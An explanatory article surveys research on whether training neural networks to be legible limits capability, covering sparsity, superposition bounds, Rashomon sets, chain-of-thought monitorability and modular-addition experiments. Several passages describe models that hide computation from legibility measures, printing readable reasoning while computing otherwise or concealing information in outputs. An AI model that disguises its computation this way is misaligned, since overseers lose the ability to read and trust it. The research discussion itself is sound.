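# Does training neural networks to be legible limit what they can learn?

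## What does it mean to train a model to be legible?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Its builders can measure how well it does the task, but they usually cannot tell from its internals how it gets its answers. Legibility is how easily a person or a simple tool can work this out, either from the internals or from reasoning that the network writes out. Some researchers apply a legibility pressure during training, meaning a penalty, reward, architecture or similar method that favours legible models over equally accurate illegible ones.

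Researchers disagree about whether pressure to be legible makes models less accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability", although they granted that very sparse models nearly always lose some accuracy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small language models at OpenAI and found that, at a fixed model size, more legible models made worse predictions. The two groups considered different models and data and meant different things by legibility, so part of their disagreement is about definitions.

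### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers. A large network has billions of weights, which hold what it has learned.

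Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that is high when the answers are bad. Then it nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. OpenAI noted in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that developers choose this procedure but not the behaviour it produces.

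Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and every layer adds to these lists. Attention components carry information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of ordinary neurons work on each list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, notes that this additive design helps analysis because a researcher can split the final list into the contributions of separate parts.

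Working out what the numbers stand for is harder. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "inside a quotation". A network would be easiest to read if every feature had its own neuron, but real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of their activations. Each neuron then takes part in at least two features, so reading one neuron alone isn't enough to tell which feature is present. Networks benefit from this sharing because they can represent more features with the same number of neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can come to respond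 to several things even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. In a model that writes code, one circuit might close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

Language models also write text, called a chain of thought, as they work toward an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats this text as one more intermediate representation. Training shapes it, as it shapes the network's activations, because it helps produce a good output. Unlike activations, a chain of thought is in ordinary language, so it can easily be mistaken for a full account of the computation. The title of *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) warns against this mistake.

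### Explaining a finished model or constraining it during training

Much interpretability research studies a finished model without changing it, using tools such as a probe, a small classifier that tests whether some fact can be recovered from the model's activations. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call this post-hoc analysis. Its common weakness is that the explanation often comes from an approximation of the model, which may differ from what the model computes. The alternative is to build transparency into the model. To pass the paper's causal test for this, a design's readable parts must be part of the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. This removes much of the gap between explanation and model, but a badly chosen design constraint damages the model itself, which a bad probe does not.

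The main constraints are these:

- Sparse weights: most connections stay at exactly zero, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs to trace.
- Sparse activations: only a few neurons may be active on any one input.
- Modules: the network consists of separate parts with limited traffic between them.
- Named concepts: the prediction must pass through a layer of human-named concepts, called a concept bottleneck, such as "wing colour" in a bird classifier.
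- Readable reasoning: training favours a chain of thought that a person or another model can follow.

Barez and colleagues distinguish named concepts, which people specify in advance, from structural constraints such as sparsity and modularity, which let the network learn its own features and only make them easier to isolate. They also expect the two to affect accuracy differently. A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when its list of concepts omits something relevant, and widening the network does not add the missing concept. Accuracy lost to sparsity, however, may return with scale.

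These constraints are only proxies for legibility, and so are the measurements researchers use to check them. OpenAI's weight-sparse work mainly measured the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could do a task, which the researchers say does not capture everything people mean by interpretability. For written reasoning, the definitions of legibility conflict. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) lists earlier work that asked whether a weak verifier can reject bad answers, whether a human can follow the text, and whether an AI judge finds meaningless passages in it. The paper itself measures whether a weaker model can finish the task given only the first part of the reasoning.

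*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that these definitions tend to merge. The first is whether a person can follow the text. The second, coverage, is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought can be very clear and still have little coverage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability" to mean how accurately a reader can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint.

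### Penalties and hard constraints

The simplest way to apply legibility pressure is to add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × illegibility penalty

The penalty is a number that rises as the model gets harder to read, such as the count of active neurons. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets how much extra task loss is acceptable to remove one unit of illegibility. The limit is 0.01 at λ = 0.01, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Rudin and colleagues write the general problem this way and also allow for a hard constraint.

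With a hard constraint, training minimises the task loss among models whose illegibility is at most some limit. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the problem in this form and remarks that the limit can make it much more difficult to solve. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show with a one-line example that the two versions are not always interchangeable, since a limit may have no λ that leads to the same model.

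Training with a penalty on illegibility can miss a compromise that a fixed limit would find. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2, and that its task loss is cos x and its illegibility is sin x. If illegibility may not exceed 0.5, the best model is x = π/6, with a task loss of 0.87 and an illegibility of 0.5. Suppose training instead minimises cos x + λ sin x, where λ ≥ 0 is the weight of the penalty. This total is concave in x for every λ, so its minimum is always at an end of the range and never at π/6. When λ is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the task loss is 0 and the illegibility is 1, double the limit. When λ is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the illegibility is 0 and the task loss is 1. The two ends tie at λ = 1. An experimenter who tried every λ would wrongly conclude that legibility is all or nothing.

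One remedy is to adjust λ during training, raising it while the model breaks the limit and lowering it once the model is well within it. Anwar and colleagues use a scheme of this type for readable reasoning, but with the objective and the constraint swapped. They maximise how much the chain of thought reveals about the output, while limiting how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can drift from those of the original model.

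The strictest option is an architecture in which no setting of the weights can break the rule. In controlled tests in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a penalty secured the wanted property only approximately and only on data like the training data, while the architecture secured it for every input. For example, if the output is a slope times a concept plus an intercept, it is a straight-line function of that concept however training goes, though a straight line may not be good enough for the task.

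### Four things that can happen to a discouraged computation

Suppose a small network has to add two numbers below 100. It reads four digits, the tens and units of each number, and produces the digits of the sum. It could use the column addition that children learn, adding the units, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. Or it could store the answer for each pair of numbers in a lookup table.

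A constraint excludes a computation if no model that satisfies the constraint, whatever its size, can carry out the computation. For example, suppose each neuron may read only one other neuron or one input digit. Each output then depends on a single input digit. Even the last digit of 47 + 38 depends on both the 7 and the 8, so the network cannot add, no matter how many neurons it has.

If the rule is relaxed to allow two connections per neuron, the network can do addition again, but it has to be larger. The tens column involves three numbers: the two tens digits and the carry. Without the rule, a single neuron could sum all three. With it, one neuron has to sum the digits and another has to add the carry to the result, though the procedure is the same. In cases like this, the computation is still possible but needs more width, parameters, tokens or training.

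Now suppose we penalise the total number of connections instead of limiting them per neuron. A table storing the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 needs a great many connections, while column addition needs few. Training that would have produced the table may now produce column addition. We call this effect selection, because the constraint changes which algorithm the network learns for the same task. Selection need not do any harm. Column addition, unlike a table, also works for pairs that never appeared in training.

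Finally, suppose the penalty counts connections only in the first few layers. Training can keep those layers almost empty, with the digits passing straight through, and build the whole table in the last layers, where no penalty applies. The legibility score is then excellent, but the addition is as hard to read as before. This is displacement, in which the computation moves to a part of the system that the legibility measure does not cover. If the network were instead trained to produce readable reasoning, it might print "7 plus 8 is 15, carry 1" while still getting the answer from the table. Displacement also happens in real networks. Barez and colleagues describe a network with an activation function meant to make neurons specialise, in which a later layer amplified the weak leftover signals and restored the overlap between features. This effect is known as smuggling.

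We can't distinguish these outcomes by accuracy alone. If accuracy falls, the constraint may have excluded the computation, or the computation may need a larger network than the one trained. Training larger networks helps determine which. If accuracy holds, the network may have changed its algorithm, or it may have moved the old one to parts that the legibility measure doesn't cover, so researchers have to examine those parts too.

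### Three ways to measure the cost

The legibility cost is the capability lost at equal compute, or the extra compute needed for equal capability. It is also called a legibility, interpretability or monitorability tax. Compute is the total amount of calculation, in training or in use. Capability may mean the loss or task accuracy, which is the share of test questions the model gets right. The three common measures are therefore loss at equal compute, compute at equal loss, and task accuracy.

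They can give very different impressions of the same model. In the hypothetical example below, each tenfold increase in compute lowers both models' loss by 0.10.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Legible model | Apparent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 1 unit of compute | 2.00 | 2.10 | 5% higher loss |
| Compute needed for a loss of 2.00 | 1 unit | 10 units | 10 times the compute |
| Accuracy on one reasoning step, at 1 unit | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
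| Accuracy on a 20-step problem, at 1 unit | 82% | 67% | 15 points |

The first two rows describe the same gap between two curves. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The last two rows also share a cause, which is a difference in accuracy per step. If a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and errors are independent, 99% accuracy per step gives about an 82% chance of success, while 98% gives about 67%. This model would therefore seem almost unimpaired on a benchmark of easy questions but severely impaired on a benchmark of long problems.

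The same name can refer to two of these measures. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" to mean the extra computation used when a smaller model reasons for longer to match a larger one while being easier to monitor. The same page also uses the term for a slightly lower pass rate when the amount of computation is held equal.

A weak model may have simple circuits only because it does less. To test claims of improved legibility, researchers therefore usually compare two models with the same prediction error (a loss-matched comparison), so that differences in legibility don't just reflect differences in skill.

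### What a network can represent, find and afford

"The network cannot learn this" can be a claim about mathematics, training or money. In the mathematical sense, it means that no setting of the weights produces the right outputs. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a target that depends on the square of a concept. At concept values of 0, 1 and 2, the right outputs are 0, 1 and 4. No straight line passes through all three points, so a model restricted to straight lines will miss at least one of them however long it trains.

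Requiring a simple solution can also make learning harder, even when an adequate simple solution exists. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on learning and discusses a case in which a simple logical formula explains the data but is computationally intractable to find, while finding a larger, less readable formula is tractable. The problem is messier in neural networks. For example, the training procedure for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which wastes part of the network for reasons unrelated to what sparse networks can express.

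Available compute is another limit. The same transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable capability, so their makers doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier. Even if a legible model could represent and learn a computation, it may be missing from every model anyone trains because learning it would take too much compute.

By itself, a failed experiment shows only that one training procedure at one size did not find a solution. Ruling out a solution requires proving that none exists. Otherwise, a better training method or a larger budget could still find one.

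## What does theory say about the cost of legibility?

Nobody has proved that legible language models must be less capable than ordinary ones, or that they can be equally capable. The existing theory covers simpler cases, such as classifiers for small tables of data and networks that compute logical ANDs. Its results differ on whether legibility reduces performance, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the data and about what legibility requires.

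### Choosing from a smaller set of models

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, by Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, starts with the set of all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) that training could return. It assumes that someone has already judged which of them are legible, so it doesn't need to define legibility. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training examples. Ordinary training returns whichever classifier in the full set makes the fewest mistakes on those examples, while training for legibility chooses only among the legible ones.

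The chosen classifier's error rate on new inputs has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error is how much higher the chosen classifier's error rate is than the best one's. It arises because a classifier can do well on a limited number of examples by luck.

Restricting the set to legible classifiers leaves the approximation error unchanged if one of the best classifiers is legible, and raises it otherwise. But the restriction often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer classifiers that could fit the training examples by chance. After m examples, the estimation error is at most about a constant times √(V/m), where V is the set's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A subset never has a larger VC dimension than the full set.

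Suppose the best classifier in the full set is wrong on 5% of inputs and the best legible one on 7%. Suppose also that with 500 training examples, estimation error adds 6 points for the full set and 2 points for the legible set, and that both estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Error, full set | Error, legible set |
|---|---|---|
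| 500 | 5 + 6 = 11% | 7 + 2 = 9% |
| 2,000 | 5 + 3 = 8% | 7 + 1 = 8% |
| 50,000 | 5 + 0.6 = 5.6% | 7 + 0.2 = 7.2% |

The same constraint helps when data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, because more data removes the benefit but leaves the harm.

The benefit can also disappear sooner than this. If a set contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink like V/m, which is faster than √(V/m). Suppose the full set has a VC dimension of 100 and contains such a classifier, while the legible set has a VC dimension of 10 and does not. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the bounds on estimation error are 100/10,000 = 1% for the full set and √(10/10,000) ≈ 3% for the legible one.

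A legible classifier can also be intractable to find, even when a simple one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three lists of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, which applies whenever every condition on at least one of the lists holds. A modest number of examples is enough to identify the rule. But no algorithm that must output a rule of this form can learn all such rules in a time that grows only polynomially with n, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

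The task becomes feasible if the answer may take a longer form. Taking one condition from each list, in every possible way, gives a set of triples, and the original rule applies exactly when every triple in the set contains at least one condition that holds. An algorithm can therefore start with all possible triples and cross out any whose conditions all fail on an example where the rule applies. With 20 variables there are 40 possible conditions (each variable or its opposite), which makes 40³ = 64,000 triples. A computer can check these quickly, but the resulting rule may be far too long for a person to read. In this example the constraint excludes nothing and in principle doesn't reduce accuracy, so its only drawback is that it makes the search harder.

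### When many models are about equally accurate

If one of the best models is already legible, requiring legibility adds no approximation error. Rudin (2018) thinks this is common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests.

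One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its predictions inform bail and parole decisions in the United States. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules. The alternative predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

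COMPAS is a weak baseline, since experts designed it by hand and its hidden formula may itself be simple. The more important comparison is with standard machine-learning methods, which, according to Rudin, are also about as accurate as interpretable ones at this task. The example also shows that a search that is hard in the worst case can be easy in practice. CORELS took under a minute to find the rule list with the best possible trade-off between mistakes and length for these data.

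Legibility can improve accuracy by exposing bad data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models let the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) explains why accurate simple models might be common. It defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models under consideration that belong to this set.

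The simplest version of their argument treats the simple models as a random sample of all the models. Suppose there are 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random sample of 526 models has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. If 5% are good, 104 models are enough, and if only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. So when a larger share of the models is good, a smaller class of simple models is likely to contain a good one.

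The researchers acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random draw. Their more realistic theorem instead assumes that similar models have similar losses and that every good model has a simple model close to it. A large Rashomon set then has room for many separate neighbourhoods, each containing a simple and accurate model. The second assumption matters most, because without it the simple models could all be elsewhere in the space, and even a very large Rashomon set could contain none of them.

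Semenova and colleagues tested the theory on 38 public classification datasets, most with 15 to 25 variables. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees for each split of the data, and ran five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five algorithms performed within about five percentage points of one another, including the simpler ones. Even a "large" ratio was around 10⁻³⁷ percent, compared with 10⁻⁴⁰ percent or less for a small one. This is a correlation on tabular data, and the researchers warn that their use of decision trees may not suit other data, such as images.

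Rudin and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from the finding. If several different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may do as well too. Next-word prediction doesn't meet this condition, because logistic regression performs far worse than a transformer, and larger transformers keep outperforming smaller ones. Rudin makes a similar exception for images and speech, where the data are raw pixels or sound and the choice of algorithm matters. Text is raw in the same sense, because nobody has reduced it to a short table of meaningful variables.

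Failing the test doesn't show that accurate legible language models are impossible. Large networks trained from different random starting weights usually reach about the same loss, so in one sense there are many good models. But the theorem applies only if each of them has a legible neighbour, and whether this is true of language models is disputed.

Rudin gives one example from images, a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a blue jay. It is about as accurate as the black-box network it came from, but its readable part is a layer at the end, fed by an ordinary deep network.

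### Computing more features than there are neurons

The most specific theory of what neural networks lose by being legible concerns superposition, which lets a network use fewer neurons than it would need if each neuron stood for one feature. Mathematicians can estimate how many neurons superposition saves in a simplified task, where every feature is either present or absent and the network has to compute ANDs of pairs of features, such as "inside a quotation and written in French".

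The legible solution uses one neuron per AND. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and turns negative totals into zero, so it outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe a solution that needs fewer neurons when few features are present in each input. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and again subtract 1, so that a neuron stays at zero unless at least two of its features are present. To check for features A and B together, they average all the neurons connected to both. If both features are present, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1. If only A is present, a neuron in the group outputs something only when it happens to be connected to another feature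 that is present, which is rare. Averaging keeps this error small. Each neuron helps check many pairs, so no single neuron has a clear meaning.

These small errors can grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. With these layers, a network d neurons wide can simulate a logical circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, on almost all inputs that keep the circuit's activity sparse.

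Adler and Shavit (2024) improve on this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, with a design that computes m ANDs without error using about √m × log m neurons in each of a fixed number of layers. They also prove that any network of this kind needs at least about √(m log m) neurons, which leaves little room for further improvement.

The lower bound comes from counting, which is easiest to see in another task they study, rearranging features into a given order. There are 1000! ways to order 1,000 features, or about 2^8,529. If one network design can produce any of these orders with suitable weights, it needs a different setting of the weights for each. Its weights must therefore hold at least 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight that is 1,067 weights, and a single layer with a square grid of weights needs at least 33 neurons to have that many. The same reasoning applied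 to ANDs gives the general bound. Turned around, it implies that a layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. (Merely storing features takes far less room, since n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n.)

The table applies these formulas to a layer of d = 1,000 neurons, using natural logarithms and setting all unknown constants to 1.

| Way of computing | Formula | Features |
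|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | d | 1,000 |
| Adler and Shavit's design | √m × log m = d | about 11,000 |
| Adler and Shavit's upper limit | d²/log d | about 145,000 |
| The limit without its logarithm | d² | 1,000,000 |

Researchers often summarise the result as "d squared, up to logarithmic factors". At this width, the logarithmic factors remove most of the million, and the unknown constants could raise or lower the figures considerably.

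The lower bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight and square weight matrices, and it is weaker if the outputs can be in any order. It doesn't depend on the activation function, and a version of it covers networks that make some mistakes.

The designs, however, work only if few features are present at once. In Adler and Shavit's design, allowing up to v features to be present at once multiplies the required size by about v × 2^v × log m. For v = 10, the first two factors alone multiply to 10,240, which would cancel the saving in the table. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Real features may also take more than two values. The advantage of superposition in a language model could therefore be much smaller than these bounds allow.

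Even taken at face value, the bounds show that a legible network needs more neurons, not that legibility rules out any computation. A layer of 1,000 single-purpose neurons can't compute 145,000 features, but a layer of 145,000 can. Adding neurons might never close the gap, though, because language may have an unlimited number of useful features that get ever rarer. In that case, a legible network of any size would leave out some features that an ordinary network of the same width could include.

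Legibility also does not obviously require many more weights. Each single-purpose neuron needs only two connections, so 145,000 of them need 290,000 weights, fewer than the million in a full 1,000 × 1,000 grid. Adler and Shavit's bound on the number of bits applies with or without superposition, and a list of each neuron's two inputs comes within a constant factor of it. So for this task, superposition reduces the number of neurons needed but hardly reduces the amount of information. In practice, the legible version may still take much more computation, because training has to find which few connections to keep, and current chips multiply full grids of numbers much faster than scattered ones.

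A network can also be legible without giving each feature its own neuron. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a fixed direction in activation space, with many more directions than neurons, and let only a few features through at a time. They estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, training such a model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary one of similar capability. They found "no obvious ceiling in capabilities", which fits the idea that legibility makes learning take more compute better than the idea that it prevents networks from learning some things. But the ordinary models in this comparison were trained on much less text, so a ceiling could still exist at lower losses than the legible models reached.

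### When the legibility score becomes the target

The superposition results also show a weakness in measuring legibility by counting the features a linear probe can find. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read the AND of every pair of input features from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. The count would therefore include many features that the network never uses.

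Critics of training for legibility think every available score has some weakness of this kind, and that training will exploit it. Nothing in the total loss distinguishes a model that has become legible from one that only scores well. Suppose three models are within reach:

| Model | Task loss | Illegibility score | Total with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.20 |
| Legible | 2.10 | 0.1 | 2.12 |
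| Disguised | 2.02 | 0.1 | 2.04 |

The disguised model does most of its computation in a form that the score doesn't detect. It has the same score as the legible model but a lower task loss, so its total is lower for every value of λ. Raising the penalty therefore never produces the legible model. A commenter in *goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion about using interpretability tools during training, made this argument: "The selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about".

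One precedent is CycleGAN, an image network that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. It hid details of the photographs in the maps as a faint pattern that people could hardly see. In language models, the usual example is SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, which some features still passed through in a form that was hard to detect. A partly disguised model may be worse than an openly illegible one, because people believe they understand it.

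A second criticism, which applies even if nothing is disguised, is that designing a penalty or an architecture requires guessing what form the readable solution takes, such as a decision tree or a network with few connections. If the guess doesn't match the real structure of the task, a weak penalty changes the model little and a strong one badly hurts its performance. For example, a small decision tree is easy to read, but good accuracy often takes hundreds of trees voting together, which are about as hard to understand as a neural network. The failure also gives little guidance about what to try next, because the designer learns only that the result is still hard to understand.

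Defenders reply that a rough guess can be useful without being right. Sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a finished network's activations using a small number of active features at a time, rely only on the rough guess that activity is sparse. Yet their features usually make more sense to people than single neurons do. Requiring sparse connections as well seems to have made OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers even easier to understand. On this view, researchers can keep adding constraints, check whether the models get easier to understand, and drop the constraints that don't help.

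The example of the disguised model also assumes that a disguised solution exists, that the training objective favors it over the legible one, and that training finds it. These conditions may not hold. If disguise raised the task loss to 2.15 in the table, the objective would favor the legible model. An architecture can also make disguise harder by leaving fewer places to hide computation. In Mack and colleagues' models, for example, features that don't get through a bottleneck cannot influence the block of neurons behind it. But they placed these bottlenecks only in front of the blocks of ordinary neurons, so the attention components could still carry other information.

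Finally, a legibility constraint may also make a model more accurate if it is based on a correct guess about the structure of the data. If the allowed set still contains the best model but leaves out many bad ones, the approximation error stays the same and the estimation error tends to fall. Critics accept this, but they doubt that anyone knows enough about the structure of language to make such a guess.

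### What experiments could settle

The superposition bounds imply that, if ordinary networks make full use of superposition, a network with one neuron per feature should do worse than an ordinary network of equal width and catch up when it is made wider. The missing accuracy should be mostly in rare features, since a network with too few neurons loses least by leaving those out. The factor by which the network must be widened should also grow with scale, because the upper limit on features per neuron is about d/log d for a network of width d, which is 145 at a width of 1,000 and about 1,100 at a width of 10,000. If the factor stayed constant as models grew, that would suggest that real networks gain much less from superposition than the bounds allow.

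Mack and colleagues trained legible models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Ordinary models reached about the same loss after 2.1 billion tokens at the smaller size and 3.0 billion at the larger. The legible models therefore used about nine times as many tokens at the smaller size and about seven times as many at the larger, so the ratio fell instead of growing. This is a first data point but a poor test, because the two legible models had different numbers of levels in their bottlenecks and neither had to use one neuron per feature.

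If legibility made some things impossible to learn, rather than increasingly hard to learn, the legible model's loss would level off above the ordinary model's, however wide the models were and however long they trained. This pattern alone would not prove that anything was impossible to learn.

Varying the amount of training data tests the constrained-learning account. If the legible set lacks the best model, legible models should do best relative to ordinary ones when data are scarce, and fall behind as data increase. The many-good-models argument implies little or no gap on tasks where very different algorithms already perform alike, so a large and lasting gap on those tasks would count against it.

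Researchers need a second measure, not used in training, to test whether training exploits a legibility score. They could train several models with increasing penalties for illegibility and ask people to predict each model's behaviour on new inputs from its readable parts. If the critics are right, the trained score will keep improving while the predictions stay poor or get worse. Defenders expect both to improve, at least when the penalty is moderate. Researchers could also disable the parts that supposedly carry out a task. If the model still performs the task, other parts must also be doing the computation.

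## Can a training constraint change which algorithm a network learns?

A training constraint can change which algorithm a network learns, at least in small networks. The clearest evidence comes from modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2. Researchers like the task because they can test a network on every possible pair of numbers and very different methods solve it. Few of the constraints in these experiments were meant to make networks legible, but they influence training as a legibility pressure would, by ruling out or penalizing some solutions.

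### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and applied weight decay, which penalises large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

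By then the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents a number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 values. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using the angle-addition identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

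sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leaves the score unchanged.

An example is 8 + 6 on a clock, with k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. 8 is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

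A lead of 0.13 is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be only 0.0015. Adding the scores from several frequencies increases the lead. If the clock network also used k = 5, the right answer would score 2 in total and the best wrong answer 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To check this account, they removed the five frequencies from the network, which left it guessing. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the rotation method accounts for nearly everything useful that the network does.

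The rotation circuit grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay, a penalty on weight size, then removed the memorised part, and only then did accuracy on unseen pairs jump. When Nanda and colleagues trained without such a penalty, this delayed jump, known as grokking, did not occur. Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the penalty determined which one the network ended up with. It didn't reduce accuracy, and it greatly improved performance on new pairs.

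The rotation method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to use the architecture to select which algorithm the network learns. To remove the freedom to memorise, its designs restrict the geometry of the network's representations or make the network combine the two numbers in a way that ignores their order.

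### The Clock and the Pizza

Ordinary neurons add their inputs, so multiplying one cosine by another is awkward for them. Attention can do it more easily, because it multiplies what it copies from each token by a strength that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed at the same strength for every token. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the transformers with normal attention used the rotation method (the "Clock"), while those with fixed attention used a different method (the "Pizza").

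The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, a little inside the circle. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, on the circle. Both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre, since 30° and 210° are opposite directions. Every answer has such a line, and the points nearest to it form two opposite slices of the disc. The network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for ordinary neurons to compute. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when −x is positive, and their sum is |x|.

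The two methods give the answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza less reliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A modulus of 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

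They used the same factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on that distance) to 1 (it hardly depends on that distance). Their example Pizza network was at 0.17 and their example Clock network at 0.85.

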